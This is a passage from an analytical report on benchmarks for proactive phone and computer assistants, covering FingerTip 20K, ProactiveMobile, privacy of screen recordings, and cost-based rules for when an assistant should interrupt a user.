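Forecasting tests measure how well an agent estimates Pr(D), but provide no information about Pr(W | D) or Pr(W | not D). For Ana's scrolling, Pr(D) is close to 1 but Pr(W | D) is close to 0, so an offer to scroll is almost never welcome. For her passport, Pr(D) is close to 0, and nearly all the value of the offer comes from Pr(W | not D). A forecasting test can't detect that value because it counts every such case as an error.

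Forecasting accuracy is a good guide to helpfulness when Pr(W | D) is high, meaning that the user would probably be glad to hand over a task she was going to do anyway. Ordering the usual coffee may be one such task. For an agent that handles only such routines, better forecasts should mean better suggestions. Act2Intention predicts whole tasks, which fit this condition better than the two minutes of taps that LongNAP predicts, because reading a suggestion card can take as long as the tap it would save. Short-range forecasts can still help an agent decide what not to suggest, because they indicate what the user is about to do herself.

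A high forecasting score is therefore decent evidence that an agent has learned a user's routines, which it must do before it can offer to take them over. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent that only reminded people of things they had forgotten could be very helpful and still score close to zero.

Researchers could estimate the missing probabilities by showing people a sample of right and wrong forecasts and asking which tasks they would have handed over. The answers would be of some use, but people are poor judges of when they want help. In a study of email writing, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), predictions based on people's behavior were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 57.7% for predictions based on their stated preferences. Neither figure is high and the difference is small, but it suggests that researchers would learn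 more by making real offers and recording how people respond.

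## Testing against what real users did

Testing an agent by making real offers to people is slow and requires an assistant that is safe to install on their phones. An easier method is to have people write down what they are about to do, record them doing it, and later check whether an agent could have guessed what they wrote. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a phone benchmark this way and treats the user's own sentence as the only correct answer. LongNAP's data came from passive recording instead, and a model had to work out afterwards what each user had been doing.

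### How users recorded their intents

Yang and colleagues recruited 95 Android users in mainland China through crowdsourcing and had them install the FingerTip app on their own phones. Their average age was 25.9, and two-thirds were students. Whenever a user had something to do on her phone, she could open FingerTip, describe her intent in one sentence and choose the kind of place she was in from a list of 12, such as residence, office or shopping mall. She then switched to the app she needed and carried out the task. At every step, FingerTip saved a screenshot, the interface text and the user's action, and uploaded them along with her sentence.

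Each recording is called an episode. If Ana had taken part, one of her episodes might have started with the sentence "Book a table for two on Saturday at seven", followed by the dozen or so screens between opening the booking app and getting a confirmation. Users recorded up to 12 episodes a day for a month, and the recording app sometimes reminded them when they woke the screen. They produced 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, or about 226 per user, averaging 11 steps per episode.

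Users wrote the sentence before they acted, so nobody had to infer their aims from the screens. Like Act2Intention, the benchmark tests whether an agent can predict whole tasks, not whether the user would have welcomed an offer of help.

### Inputs and scoring

For each test case, the agent receives:

- a profile with the user's age, sex, occupation, city, marital status and phone brand
- the time, to the second
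- the kind of place the user is in
- up to 20 of her recent intents, with the time and place of each
- between zero and three screenshots from the start of the episode

The model must reply with one sentence in Chinese that names the app and the user's goal. The training data come from the first three-fifths of each user's episodes, and the 1,000 test cases come from the last fifth. A model can therefore learn a user's habits only from earlier behavior.

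Yang and colleagues report a similarity score and a success rate. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of two measures. One comes from an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The other uses edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. Edit distance can be small even when a suggestion is wrong. If Ana wants to eat at seven, "Book a table for two at eight" is the wrong suggestion, but it differs from "Book a table for two at seven" by only five characters out of 29.

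For the success rate, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, labels whether the guess and the user's sentence express the same intent. This is easier to interpret, but it depends on how strict the judge is about details such as the hour. Yang and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the judge.

### How well models and people guessed

In the main results, the models saw no screenshots and had to guess from the profile, the time, the place and past intents.

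| Who guessed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max, the best general model | 12.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 episodes | 11.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 16,000 episodes | 26.0% |
| People | 30.3% |

The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The human guesses came from 20 annotators and covered 400 of the test cases. The annotators had not taken part in the recording, so they were guessing about strangers. A user's partner or close friend might have done better.

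The fine-tuned model scored lower than the human annotators, but the difference could be due to chance. If the test cases are independent, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 23% to 29% for the model and 26% to 35% for the annotators. The comparison is also uneven, because the model was trained on 16,000 earlier episodes that the annotators hadn't studied.

Much of what the model learned seems to apply to people in general. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues removed three users from the training data. The resulting model scored 19.9% on the full test and 15.1% on 126 cases from those three users, though this is a small sample.

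Time was the most useful clue about the user's circumstances. Without it, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 7.2% to 4.1%. The model made only 7 fewer correct guesses out of 1,000 without the profile and 11 fewer without the kind of place. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

### Why a perfect score is impossible

Even an agent that knew a user's habits perfectly would often guess wrong, because people don't do the same thing every time their circumstances look the same. Suppose that when Ana picks up her phone at noon on a Friday, the probabilities of what she does next are as follows:

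| App she opens | Likeliest task in that app | Probability of that task | Probability of all other tasks in that app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivery | Ordering noodles | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chat | Replying to Ben | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Music | Playing her lunch playlist | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Browser | Reading the news | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An agent does best by guessing noodles every Friday, which will be right 30% of the time in the long run. Varying the guess lowers its accuracy. If it guessed noodles on half of the Fridays and a reply to Ben on the other half, it would be right 25% of the time.

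More generally, let x be everything the agent receives and p(i | x) the probability that the user's intent is i in that situation. The highest possible success rate with one guess is then

Σₓ P(x) × max over i of p(i | x)

This ceiling is the probability of the most likely intent, averaged over all the situations in the test. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that it equals one minus the Bayes error rate, the share of cases that even the best possible predictor would get wrong. If half of the test cases were like Ana's Fridays and the most likely task in the other half had a probability of 0.9, the ceiling would be 60%.

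Yang and colleagues don't estimate the ceiling for their own test. It is unlikely to be much below 30%, since the annotators reached that score. One could try to estimate it from the entropy of users' behavior, a measure of unpredictability in bits. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) gives the usual equation, where S is the entropy, M is the number of different things the user does and Π is the ceiling:

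S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (M − 1)

FingerTip 20K has 40 categories of intent. If a user's entropy were 4 bits, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tasks, the ceiling on accuracy, Π, would be about 43%. But Xu and colleagues warn that entropy estimates are unreliable for short records, and 226 intents per user may be too few. The ceiling is also higher when the guess can be less precise, for example if the judge accepts "order lunch" and the agent doesn't have to name the dish.

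The best achievable score should be higher for routines, and newer models have been tested on routines alone. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the last fifth of the records of 91 FingerTip users for tasks that the same person had often done before at similar times and in similar places. Annotators confirmed 215 of these as routines, including app sign-ins, alarms and weather checks. A typical user had only a few, and some had none.

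With the same judge, GPT-5.1 guessed 32.0% of these routines correctly and QwenVL-Max 34.8%. In the original test, Qwen-VL-Max scored 6.9%. The two versions of the model and their inputs may not be identical, but a fivefold difference suggests that much of the difficulty depends on which cases are chosen. Lyu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a memory that groups a user's repeated tasks, which raised its score to 36.3%. It still missed nearly two-thirds of the tasks, although annotators had chosen them because they recur. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, because a user who checks the weather most mornings can also have other morning routines.

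### How opening screenshots change the test

Screenshots from the start of an episode raise the ceiling because they show what the user has already begun. If the agent can see which app Ana opened, it can guess the most likely task in that app. It would then be right 70% of the time (the sum of the table's third column) instead of 30%, even though it knows no more about her Fridays than before. It is now mostly recognizing a task she has already started rather than anticipating one.

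All the models Yang and colleagues tried did better with more screenshots. With 20 past intents, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 7.2% with no screenshots to 9.9% with three. When another model picked the most relevant intents from the user's whole history, it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%. The researchers still used no screenshots for their main results because adding more "would lose the predictive meaning of this task". Late guesses are also less useful, because by the third screenshot the user has already taken two of about 11 steps.

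Screenshots did not make up for missing history. With three screenshots but no past intents, GPT-4.1 was right only 4.3% of the time. Its sentences were still more similar to the users' (0.45) than when it had past intents but no screenshots (0.35). It probably named the right app but the wrong task, which supports the argument in *ProactiveMobile* (2026) that similarity is a poor measure of a suggestion.

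Scores are therefore comparable only when the agents saw the same number of screenshots. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small model that searches the training data for intents from similar situations and passes them to Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which was not fine-tuned. With this help, Qwen scored 26.5% with two screenshots and 26.2% with three. They compare this with the fine-tuned model's 26.0%, but that figure appears to come from the harder test without screenshots, and the difference is at most five cases in 1,000. The result is still impressive, since Qwen alone scores 3.1% without screenshots, but it doesn't show that this method anticipates what users want better than fine-tuning.

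### What several guesses would change

A phone can show more than one suggestion. With three guesses, the highest possible success rate for Ana's Fridays is 65%, the combined probability of her three most likely tasks (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15). Yang and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4.1 list possible intents with their probabilities, and counted a success if any of the top three matched the user's sentence. The success rate rose from 7.2% to 11.1%.

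Researchers who predict which app a user will open next often score several guesses at a time. *LLMApp* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures how often the right app is among a model's top k predictions. This suits phones because they can show several predictions at once. *Context-Based Prediction of App Usage* (2015) describes a bar that usually shows four app icons, which change with the time, the place and the state of the phone.

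A top-three score is a fair measure for a row of shortcuts, because a user can take in four icons at a glance and ignore the wrong ones. Three written suggestions take longer to read, and if Ana has to read all three to find the useful one, she might order her noodles faster without them. The score overstates how well an agent would do if it shows only one card or starts the task by itself, because only its first guess would matter. The score also counts only one action as correct, so an agent that made three helpful offers would fail if the user did something else.

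### What the recordings leave out

Users opened the FingerTip app when they had a task in mind, so every episode contains a task. The prompt also tells the model to output only the user's intent. The benchmark has no cases where the agent should stay silent, so, like AndroidWorld, it can't detect an agent that offers help too often. To test restraint, Lyu and colleagues had to collect 100 more moments when the user needed no help.

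The method also favors tasks that are easy to describe in a sentence. Someone who picks up the phone out of boredom and drifts from a video to a chat may have no intent to write down. Yang and colleagues told users to avoid vague descriptions and needless steps, and they deleted low-quality episodes. This makes the reference answers clearer, but it also makes the episodes tidier than everyday phone use.

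Act2Intention relies less on users remembering to record, because a box appeared whenever they switched apps. But the manufacturer that collected the data withheld the participants' ages, genders and technical backgrounds, and how it recruited them. Yang and colleagues do describe their users, who were mostly young and used Chinese apps, so other users' habits and screens may be quite different.

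Neither method captures a task that the user hasn't thought of, such as renewing Ana's passport. Researchers could find some of these tasks by reviewing the recordings with users at the end of the month and asking what they had forgotten or would have liked help with.

Private tasks are missing too, because Yang and colleagues asked users not to upload anything private. A careful user would leave out bank transfers, medical appointments and many conversations, even though she might want help with some of them. Even Ana's dinner might be left out, because the screenshots would include messages from Ben, who never agreed to take part.

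### How privacy limits the data

Users could review and delete their uploads. Yang and colleagues then looked through the data by hand and removed anything obviously private. Next, a model, Qwen-VL-Max, checked the first and last screenshots of each episode, and people rechecked the episodes it flagged. The model did not see the screenshots in between, so private details there could be caught only by hand, among more than 200,000 screenshots.

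*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) tested models on 4,080 screenshots with the private regions marked. The models could often tell that a screenshot contained private information, but struggled to locate it or judge whether the task required it. It therefore makes sense to use a model to flag whole episodes. Discarding a flagged episode is safer than trusting a model to black out the right words, but it also removes a test case.

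Removing names is not enough to make a user anonymous. In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) studied which apps 3.5 million people in 33 countries used over 12 months. The four least popular apps each person had used were enough to single out the records of 91.2% of them, while four of their apps chosen at random singled out 21.8%. An attacker would rarely know someone's four rarest apps and would still need other data to attach a name to the record. But the FingerTip data also includes times, places, profiles and the screens themselves.

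Those screens can be distinctive. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) examined FingerTip recordings from 83 users and found labels that appeared for only one user of an app, such as the name of a shop in the user's orders or an unread group chat. Many of these labels may also have appeared on the phones of thousands of people outside this small sample, but a combination of several could still point to one person. Yang and colleagues warn that detailed recordings may allow re-identification even after anonymization.

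Hiding parts of the screen reduces the risk but can remove the clues an agent needs. Shen (2026), in *CAPED*, tries to avoid this with a filter that shows a device agent only what its current task requires. In a test with planted private details, the filter cut a weighted measure of leakage from 0.766 to 0.268 while the agent still completed most of its work. A proactive agent has no task yet, so such a filter would have no basis for selecting what to show. In Ana's chat, the restaurant, the hour and Ben's name are private, but they are also the evidence for the suggestion.

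Researchers could replace those details with invented ones, so that a fictional Ben proposes a fictional restaurant. Yang and colleagues mention synthetic replay as a technique to explore before anyone uses such recordings on a large scale. Using invented details would protect the people in the recordings and let researchers test more kinds of task, but the test would depend partly on what its designers invented.

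## Scoring when several suggestions would be right

In response to Ana and Ben's chat, an agent could offer to book the table, add the dinner to Ana's calendar or remind her on Saturday afternoon, and she might be glad of any of the three. Under FingerTip 20K, only the task she wrote down and then did herself would count as correct.

Suppose an agent suggests the booking 50% of the time, the calendar entry 30%, the reminder 10% and something useless 10%. The agent scores 30% if the calendar entry is the only reference answer, but 90% if the test accepts all three good suggestions.

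Test designers who invent a user instead of recording a real one can list several acceptable suggestions. But someone has to write that list, and the test needs a way to decide whether the agent's suggestion matches anything on it.

### Three ways to match a suggestion to an answer

The easiest way to score a suggestion is to compare its wording with the reference answer, as FingerTip 20K's similarity score does. Suppose the reference answer is "Book a table for two at 7", and the phone has a function called book_table that takes the number of people and the time.

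| Suggestion | Compared as text | Compared as a function call |
|---|---|---|
| Book a table for two at 8 | One character out of 25 differs | book_table(people=2, time=20:00), which is wrong |
| Reserve dinner for Ana and Ben, seven in the evening | Few words in common | book_table(people=2, time=19:00), which is right |

An embedding model would probably recognize the second suggestion as a paraphrase but would also rate the first as very similar, because both sentences are about a table for two.

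An LLM judge can notice that the hour is wrong, though the score then depends on how strict the judge is.

With function calls, the agent has to name a function and fill in its parameters, so a program can compare the two times directly. The call also shows what the phone would do if Ana tapped the card.

*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) applies this method to a task very similar to the dinner example. The agent reads a user's chats in batches and keeps her timetable up to date by inserting, updating or deleting events. A program checks that times and participants match exactly. If Ben moves the dinner from seven to eight, one agent might update the entry while another deletes it and inserts a new one. Both produce the same timetable, so *ProEvent* also scores the final timetable. An event is correct only if every detail is right, and a timetable only if every event is. GPT-5.1 got about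 half of the events right, but only 26.7% of the timetables.

Even this test needs an LLM judge for locations, because people can describe the same place in many ways. The test avoids the problem of several good suggestions by using a task with one correct result. An agent that offered to book Ana's table would get no credit, because the test covers only the timetable.

### How ProactiveMobile builds a test case

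*ProactiveMobile* represents suggestions as function calls and accepts several answers as correct. Researchers at Xiaomi and three universities built it. Its 3,660 test cases cover 14 areas of phone use, such as office work and food. Half of the cases describe the user's recent actions in text, and the other half show them in about eight screenshots each.

The agent receives four kinds of context. In one published case, they are:

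- **User profile:** a 25-year-old photography enthusiast who buys from American online shops and prefers the payment app Wise for its low fees
- **Device status:** a phone in Sydney on a Tuesday morning, with an Amazon notification about items left in the shopping cart
- **World information:** the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars, along with news of a planned Mars program
- **Trajectory:** 12 screenshots that end with the user checking that exchange rate

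The accepted suggestion is to open Wise, check the rate there and complete the payment.

The researchers produced the cases in five steps:

1. **Write the context.** They started with recordings of phone use and the commands that went with them. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, chosen at random, wrote the profile, device status and world information. Another model, o1, checked whether the result was plausible.
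2. **Propose answers.** Six models suggested what the user might want next, giving 30 candidates per case. Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped candidates with the same meaning and kept the three groups with the most support.
3. **Add noise.** Gemini 2.5 Pro added 5 to 20 times as much irrelevant text as relevant text.
4. **Translate the answers.** Claude Sonnet 4 turned each suggestion into calls to functions from a fixed pool of 63.
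5. **Review the case.** Automatic rules removed badly formatted entries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rest for consistency. Three trained annotators from a team of 30 then labeled each case independently, and it stayed in only if at least two agreed. The cleaning took four months and cost $210,000.

Each case has one to three accepted answers. Screenshot cases average 2.0 and text cases 1.5, so many text cases have only one. The public release of *ProactiveMobile* has 3,658 cases. It has 61 functions because the researchers merged those that overlapped.

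The function pool limits which suggestions can count as correct. If no function fits a suggestion, its answer becomes an empty list, which the dataset also uses for moments when the user needs nothing. If the best offer to Ana were to split the bill with Ben, but the pool had no function for that, the offer could count as a false trigger, meaning a suggestion in a silence case.

Translation can also lose part of an answer. In the Sydney case, the accepted sentence offers to check the rate and complete the payment, but the accepted function call only checks the rate.

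### The matching rule and the two scores

The agent makes one suggestion, written both as a sentence and as a list of function calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the suggestion is functionally equivalent to any of the accepted answers. If so, the agent succeeds.

The judge is necessary because function calls with the same meaning can still differ in wording. For example, the function for booking transport accepts a departure time either as a full date and time or as a phrase such as "09:00 tomorrow morning". A program that checked for identical text would treat these as different even if they meant the same time.

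If nothing matches, the case counts as a failure. The second stage then finds the accepted answer whose function names are closest to the agent's, measured by F1 and ignoring parameters and order. This comparison helps researchers analyze the mistake but doesn't change the score.

Suppose the accepted answers for Ana list a booking and a calendar entry separately. An agent that offers to do both matches neither answer as a whole, so it would probably fail. Its F1 score against the booking would be 2/3, because one of its two functions is correct (precision 1/2) and it includes the only one required (recall 1). PIRA-Bench avoids this problem by comparing whole sets of intents.

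*ProactiveMobile* reports two scores:

Success rate = cases with a match / all cases

False trigger rate = silence cases with a suggestion / all silence cases

### Results in the 2026 conference version

The final version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, gives these results:

| Model | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 20.8% | 13.8% |
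| o1 | 17.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 1.6% | 67.6% |

The top-scoring model is a small open model that the researchers trained on 8,876 other cases. They conclude that proactivity is a specialized skill that general models lack but can learn. The training clearly helped, but the model may also have learned how this dataset's answers fill in the parameters. When only the function names have to match, o1 does better, getting 54.2% of cases right compared with 45.3% for the fine-tuned model. On 64 cases from two areas missing from the training data, the fine-tuned model succeeded 20.3% of the time and o1 15.6%, a difference of about three cases.

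The success rate also seems not to count correct silence as a success. In *Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 of the 3,660 cases call for silence, and the fine-tuned model made no suggestion in about 86% of these. If these correct silences counted, they alone would give the model a success rate of 29%, above the 20.8% it received.

This affects how to read an experiment in which the researchers trained the same model to write its output in four different formats:

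| What the model writes | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Function call only | 9.2% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning, then function call | 6.4% | 93.1% |
| Sentence, then function call | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning, sentence, then function call | 8.0% | 2.1% |

Without the sentence, the model made a suggestion in nearly every case where it should have stayed silent. The sentence may help so much because it lets the model write "No recommendation" before it starts a function call. Adding reasoning as well almost eliminated false triggers but cut the success rate by more than half.

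Some of that drop comes from the scoring. If every correct decision to suggest nothing counted as a success, the version without reasoning would score about 50% and the version with it about 42%. Reasoning would still lower the score, but by a much smaller proportion.

### Scores of newer models

Ding and colleagues, who include several of the same Xiaomi researchers, tested newer models on the benchmark with the same judge. GPT-5.5 scored 33.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 32.2%, o3 30.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.0%. Their own system scored 41.2%, with a false trigger rate of 7.2%. It uses a small classifier to decide whether to make a suggestion and to shorten the list of functions. A larger model then writes the suggestion.

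These figures are probably not comparable with the older ones, although they look like rapid progress. The new text scores probably count it as a success when the model correctly makes no suggestion, while the old ones don't. When Ding and colleagues put their classifier in front of the original fine-tuned model, its success rate on text cases rose from 26.0% to 62.2%. Its false trigger rate on those cases fell only from 8.5% to 1.6%, so fewer false triggers can explain less than seven points of the increase. The shorter function list is unlikely to explain the rest, because success on screenshot cases fell from 15.6% to 12.6%.

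The screenshot scores show no such jump and are safer to compare. GPT-5 scored 8.1%, o1 12.5%, the original fine-tuned model 15.6%, the new two-stage system 17.2% and GPT-5.5 18.4%. The last two are too close to rank, since the margin of error on 1,832 cases is nearly two points either way. General models have improved a lot, but the best of them still failed on more than four out of five screenshot cases. The successors to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are already out, may do better.

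### When models write the answers and the context

Three of the models in the original ranking, o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also proposed candidate answers. GPT-5 did not, so part of o1's lead over GPT-5 may come from o1's answers matching its own earlier suggestions. Proposing candidates didn't guarantee a good score, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both finished below GPT-5. The researchers could measure the effect by removing each model's candidates in turn, regrouping the rest and checking whether that model's score dropped.

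A bigger problem is that common suggestions can displace rare ones before annotators see them. Suppose Ana is booking her flight to Japan and only one of the 30 candidate suggestions is to renew her passport. If three other suggestions, such as finding a hotel, are more common, no annotator will see the one about her passport. The annotators check facts, logic and feasibility, which works well for catching bad answers but not for finding missing ones. A high score therefore shows that an agent makes the suggestions that several models from 2024 and 2025 would have made and that people found acceptable. A better agent could lose points for suggesting something those models missed.

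The context may also reveal too much. The researchers removed each of the four kinds of context in turn, and removing the trajectory made very little difference. Without it, the fine-tuned model's success rate rose from 20.8% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 11.4% to 12.0%, while o1's fell from 17.0% to 15.6%. They explain that the sources overlap, as they often do on real phones.

The overlap here is partly artificial, though. A model wrote the profile, device status and world information after seeing the recording and its command, so it could put the important clues into the text. A real phone doesn't usually contain a written description of its owner's interest in cameras and preference for Wise. Because of the overlap, a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can work out what somebody wants from watching the screen.

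The screenshot cases must be harder for some reason besides the one the researchers give for the low scores, which is that models have trouble interpreting the images. In the same experiment, with the trajectories removed from both halves of the test, the fine-tuned model still scored only 15.1% on the screenshot cases, compared with 29.3% on the text cases.

### Easy cases that most models fail

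*ProactiveMobile* sorts its cases into three levels of difficulty, using a panel of five models. A case is easy if at least four of the models solved it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both on the panel, yet they succeeded on 12.7% and 14.3% of the easy cases.

These numbers can't come from the same answers scored by the same rule. At most one panel model can have failed any easy case, so at least one of these two must have succeeded on each one. Their success rates on easy cases should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 27%.

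*ProactiveMobile* doesn't explain the discrepancy or define what counted as a correct prediction for the panel. A looser standard would explain much of it. If only the function names have to match, the two models score 40.6% and 45.4% on the easy cases, still short of 100%. The panel may also have answered an earlier version of the cases or used a different prompt. Random variation between runs probably contributed too, because the researchers used settings that let a model answer the same prompt differently.

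Five doctoral researchers rated the difficulty of a sample of cases and agreed with the assigned levels more than 95% of the time. This suggests that the levels match how people judge difficulty, but it doesn't show that most models can solve the easy cases.

### What 98% agreement shows about the judge

The researchers report in a footnote that the judge agreed with human experts 98% of the time. They don't say how many cases they checked, how they chose them or what kinds of disagreement they found. The 95% confidence interval would be about 93% to 99% with 100 cases and about 97% to 99% with 1,000.

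The mix of cases matters even more, because most suggestions fail. The untrained Qwen model succeeded only 1.6% of the time. If the experts also accepted about 1.6% of its suggestions, a judge that rejected all of them unread would agree with the experts about 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

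If the judge and the experts each accept 20% of suggestions, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94, which is excellent. If each accepts only 2%, they would agree by chance about 96% of the time, and the same 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, which is mediocre.

A 2% error rate could affect close rankings. The fine-tuned model leads o1 by 3.8 points, and the judge's mistakes could shift that gap by four points if they all helped the fine-tuned model and hurt o1. Such one-sided mistakes are unlikely, and they couldn't explain the larger lead over GPT-5. But the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also one of the ranked models and wrote some of the candidate answers, so the researchers should report its agreement with experts separately for each model. Its own low score is mildly reassuring, since any bias toward its own answers evidently isn't strong enough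 to rank it first.

In the Sydney case, GPT-5 and o1 made no suggestion. The fine-tuned model chose the right function, bank and service, but left out the task of checking the exchange rate. The judge has to decide whether that suggestion is still correct. An expert could reasonably say that asking for Wise's currency service implies checking the rate, or that a call with no task does nothing useful.

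Agreement on such questions shows only that the judge can match suggestions to the list. To estimate how many good suggestions the list leaves out, researchers could ask people about a sample of the rejected suggestions.

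## When saying nothing is the right answer

Even if an agent could list every suggestion Ana might like, it would still have to decide whether any was worth interrupting her for. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives the usual rule for that decision.

### A rule for interrupting

Horvitz's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that she would want to schedule something because of it. She either wants help or doesn't, and the assistant either steps in or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. If u is the value of an outcome to the user, the expected values of the assistant's two options are:

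Stepping in: p × u(step in, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(step in, unwanted)

Staying silent: p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

Let B be what the user gains from help she wants, u(step in, wanted) − u(silent, wanted). Let C be what she loses from an interruption she doesn't want, u(silent, unwanted) − u(step in, unwanted). Stepping in is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

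p > C / (C + B)

In the earlier example, there was a 60% chance that Ana wanted a table, but an agent that chose the most probable set of intents stayed silent. Suppose a useful card saves her 60 seconds, and a needless one takes her five seconds to read and dismiss. The agent should then offer the card whenever the chance that she wants a table is above 5/65, or about 8%. At 60%, it should make the offer, which saves her an average of 34 seconds (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 5).

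The threshold changes with the circumstances. If Ana is giving a presentation from her phone, the card would appear in front of her colleagues, and she might give up two minutes to avoid that. The threshold rises to 120/180, or 67%, and the agent should keep quiet. Horvitz gives milder examples. A needless interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task and less when the screen has room to spare. Missing a chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold.

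LookOut could also ask before acting, which adds a second threshold. Suppose the agent could book the table outright. This would save Ana 65 seconds if she wanted the table, but she would have to make a ten-minute phone call if she didn't. Booking is then better than asking only if p is above 99%. Between 8% and 99%, the agent should show her the card.

### Getting the probabilities right

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is good. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a version with two estimates, one for whether the user needs help and one for whether she would accept the offer. Their agent speaks if

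Pr(accept) ≥ C / (C + Pr(need) × B)

where B is now the cost of failing to give help that she needs and would accept. With the costs from Ana's card, an offer must have at least a 14% chance of acceptance if the probability of need is 50%, and about 63% if it is 5%.

Fu and colleagues tried several thresholds with a small model, Qwen3-8B, without special training. They tested it on ProactiveBench, a benchmark of computer activity in coding, writing and daily life (unrelated to ProactBench, the chatbot test). A plain cutoff of 50% gave an F1 score of 80.7%. A fixed cutoff calculated from the costs gave 46.8%, and the two-estimate version gave 70.3%.

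They blame poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But the model probably also ranked the cases poorly. The cost-based cutoff was so strict that recall fell from 92% to 39%. If the ranking had been roughly right, the few suggestions that passed should have been correct more often. Instead, precision fell from 72% to 60%. After training and an adjustment to its probabilities, the model reached 98.9% recall and 77.1% precision.

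The harm done by an unwanted suggestion or by missed help is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues treat both as constant, though they point out that missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the thresholds directly.

### Why rare needs matter

An agent on a phone could make a suggestion at many points in the day, but at most of them the user needs nothing. Suppose there are 200 such points a day and the user needs help at 10 of them. If the agent makes the right suggestion at 85% of those 10 and an unneeded one (a false trigger) at 10% of the other 190, it makes 8.5 right suggestions and 19 wrong ones a day. About two in three of its suggestions are wrong.

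In general, if π is the share of decision points with a real need, r is the recall and f is the false trigger rate, then

Share of suggestions that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same agent can look excellent or terrible depending on π:

| Real needs per 200 decision points | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 10 | 89% |
| 50 | 42.5 | 15 | 74% |
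| 10 | 8.5 | 19 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 19.8 | 8% |

A test with equal numbers of needs and silence cases would therefore overstate how often this agent's suggestions would be right on Ana's phone. For half of them to be right there, the agent would need a false trigger rate of about 4.5%, and for nine in ten, 0.5%.

The error rates are also easy to confuse because their names are similar. The false-alarm rate in *PRISM* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, which would be 69% for this agent. The false trigger rate in *ProactiveMobile* is the share of cases calling for silence in which the agent makes a suggestion, which would be 10%.

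Being wrong two times in three may still be acceptable. With the earlier figures, the agent saves Ana 510 seconds a day and wastes 95, so she gains about seven minutes. She would be better off without it only if each needless card took up more than 27 seconds of her time. This assumes, however, that the nineteenth needless card of the day bothers her no more than the first. She might well stop reading the cards and miss the useful ones too.

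Few studies indicate how rare needs are in practice. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and divided it into events, each a stretch of activity in one app window. In 7,222 of the 28,528 events (25.3%), the person was using an AI system such as a chatbot. This share is only a rough guide to π, because it leaves out needs that people never took to an AI system and includes questions they may have preferred to ask for themselves. The requests also came in bursts separated by long gaps, so even an accurate daily average would be wrong for most hours of the day.

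Tang and colleagues tested timing on moments when users turned to AI and similar moments when they didn't. They don't state the proportions, but we can work them out from the scores of the best untrained model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its accuracy of 64.4%, precision of 60.8% and recall of 81.1% are consistent only if users wanted help in half of the cases. The model therefore made suggestions in 52% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. If users wanted help in only 25.3% of cases, as in the full recordings, the same error rates would mean that only about 34% of its suggestions came when help was wanted. The real figure would probably be higher, because the recordings include many moments when silence is easy to get right, such as periods of inactivity, that the researchers left out of the test.

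Training data can have the same problem. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. Unless corrected, a model trained on that mix will overestimate p for a user who rarely receives invitations by email. LookOut could partly correct itself because it kept learning from each user's own mail.

### How PIRA-Bench tests restraint

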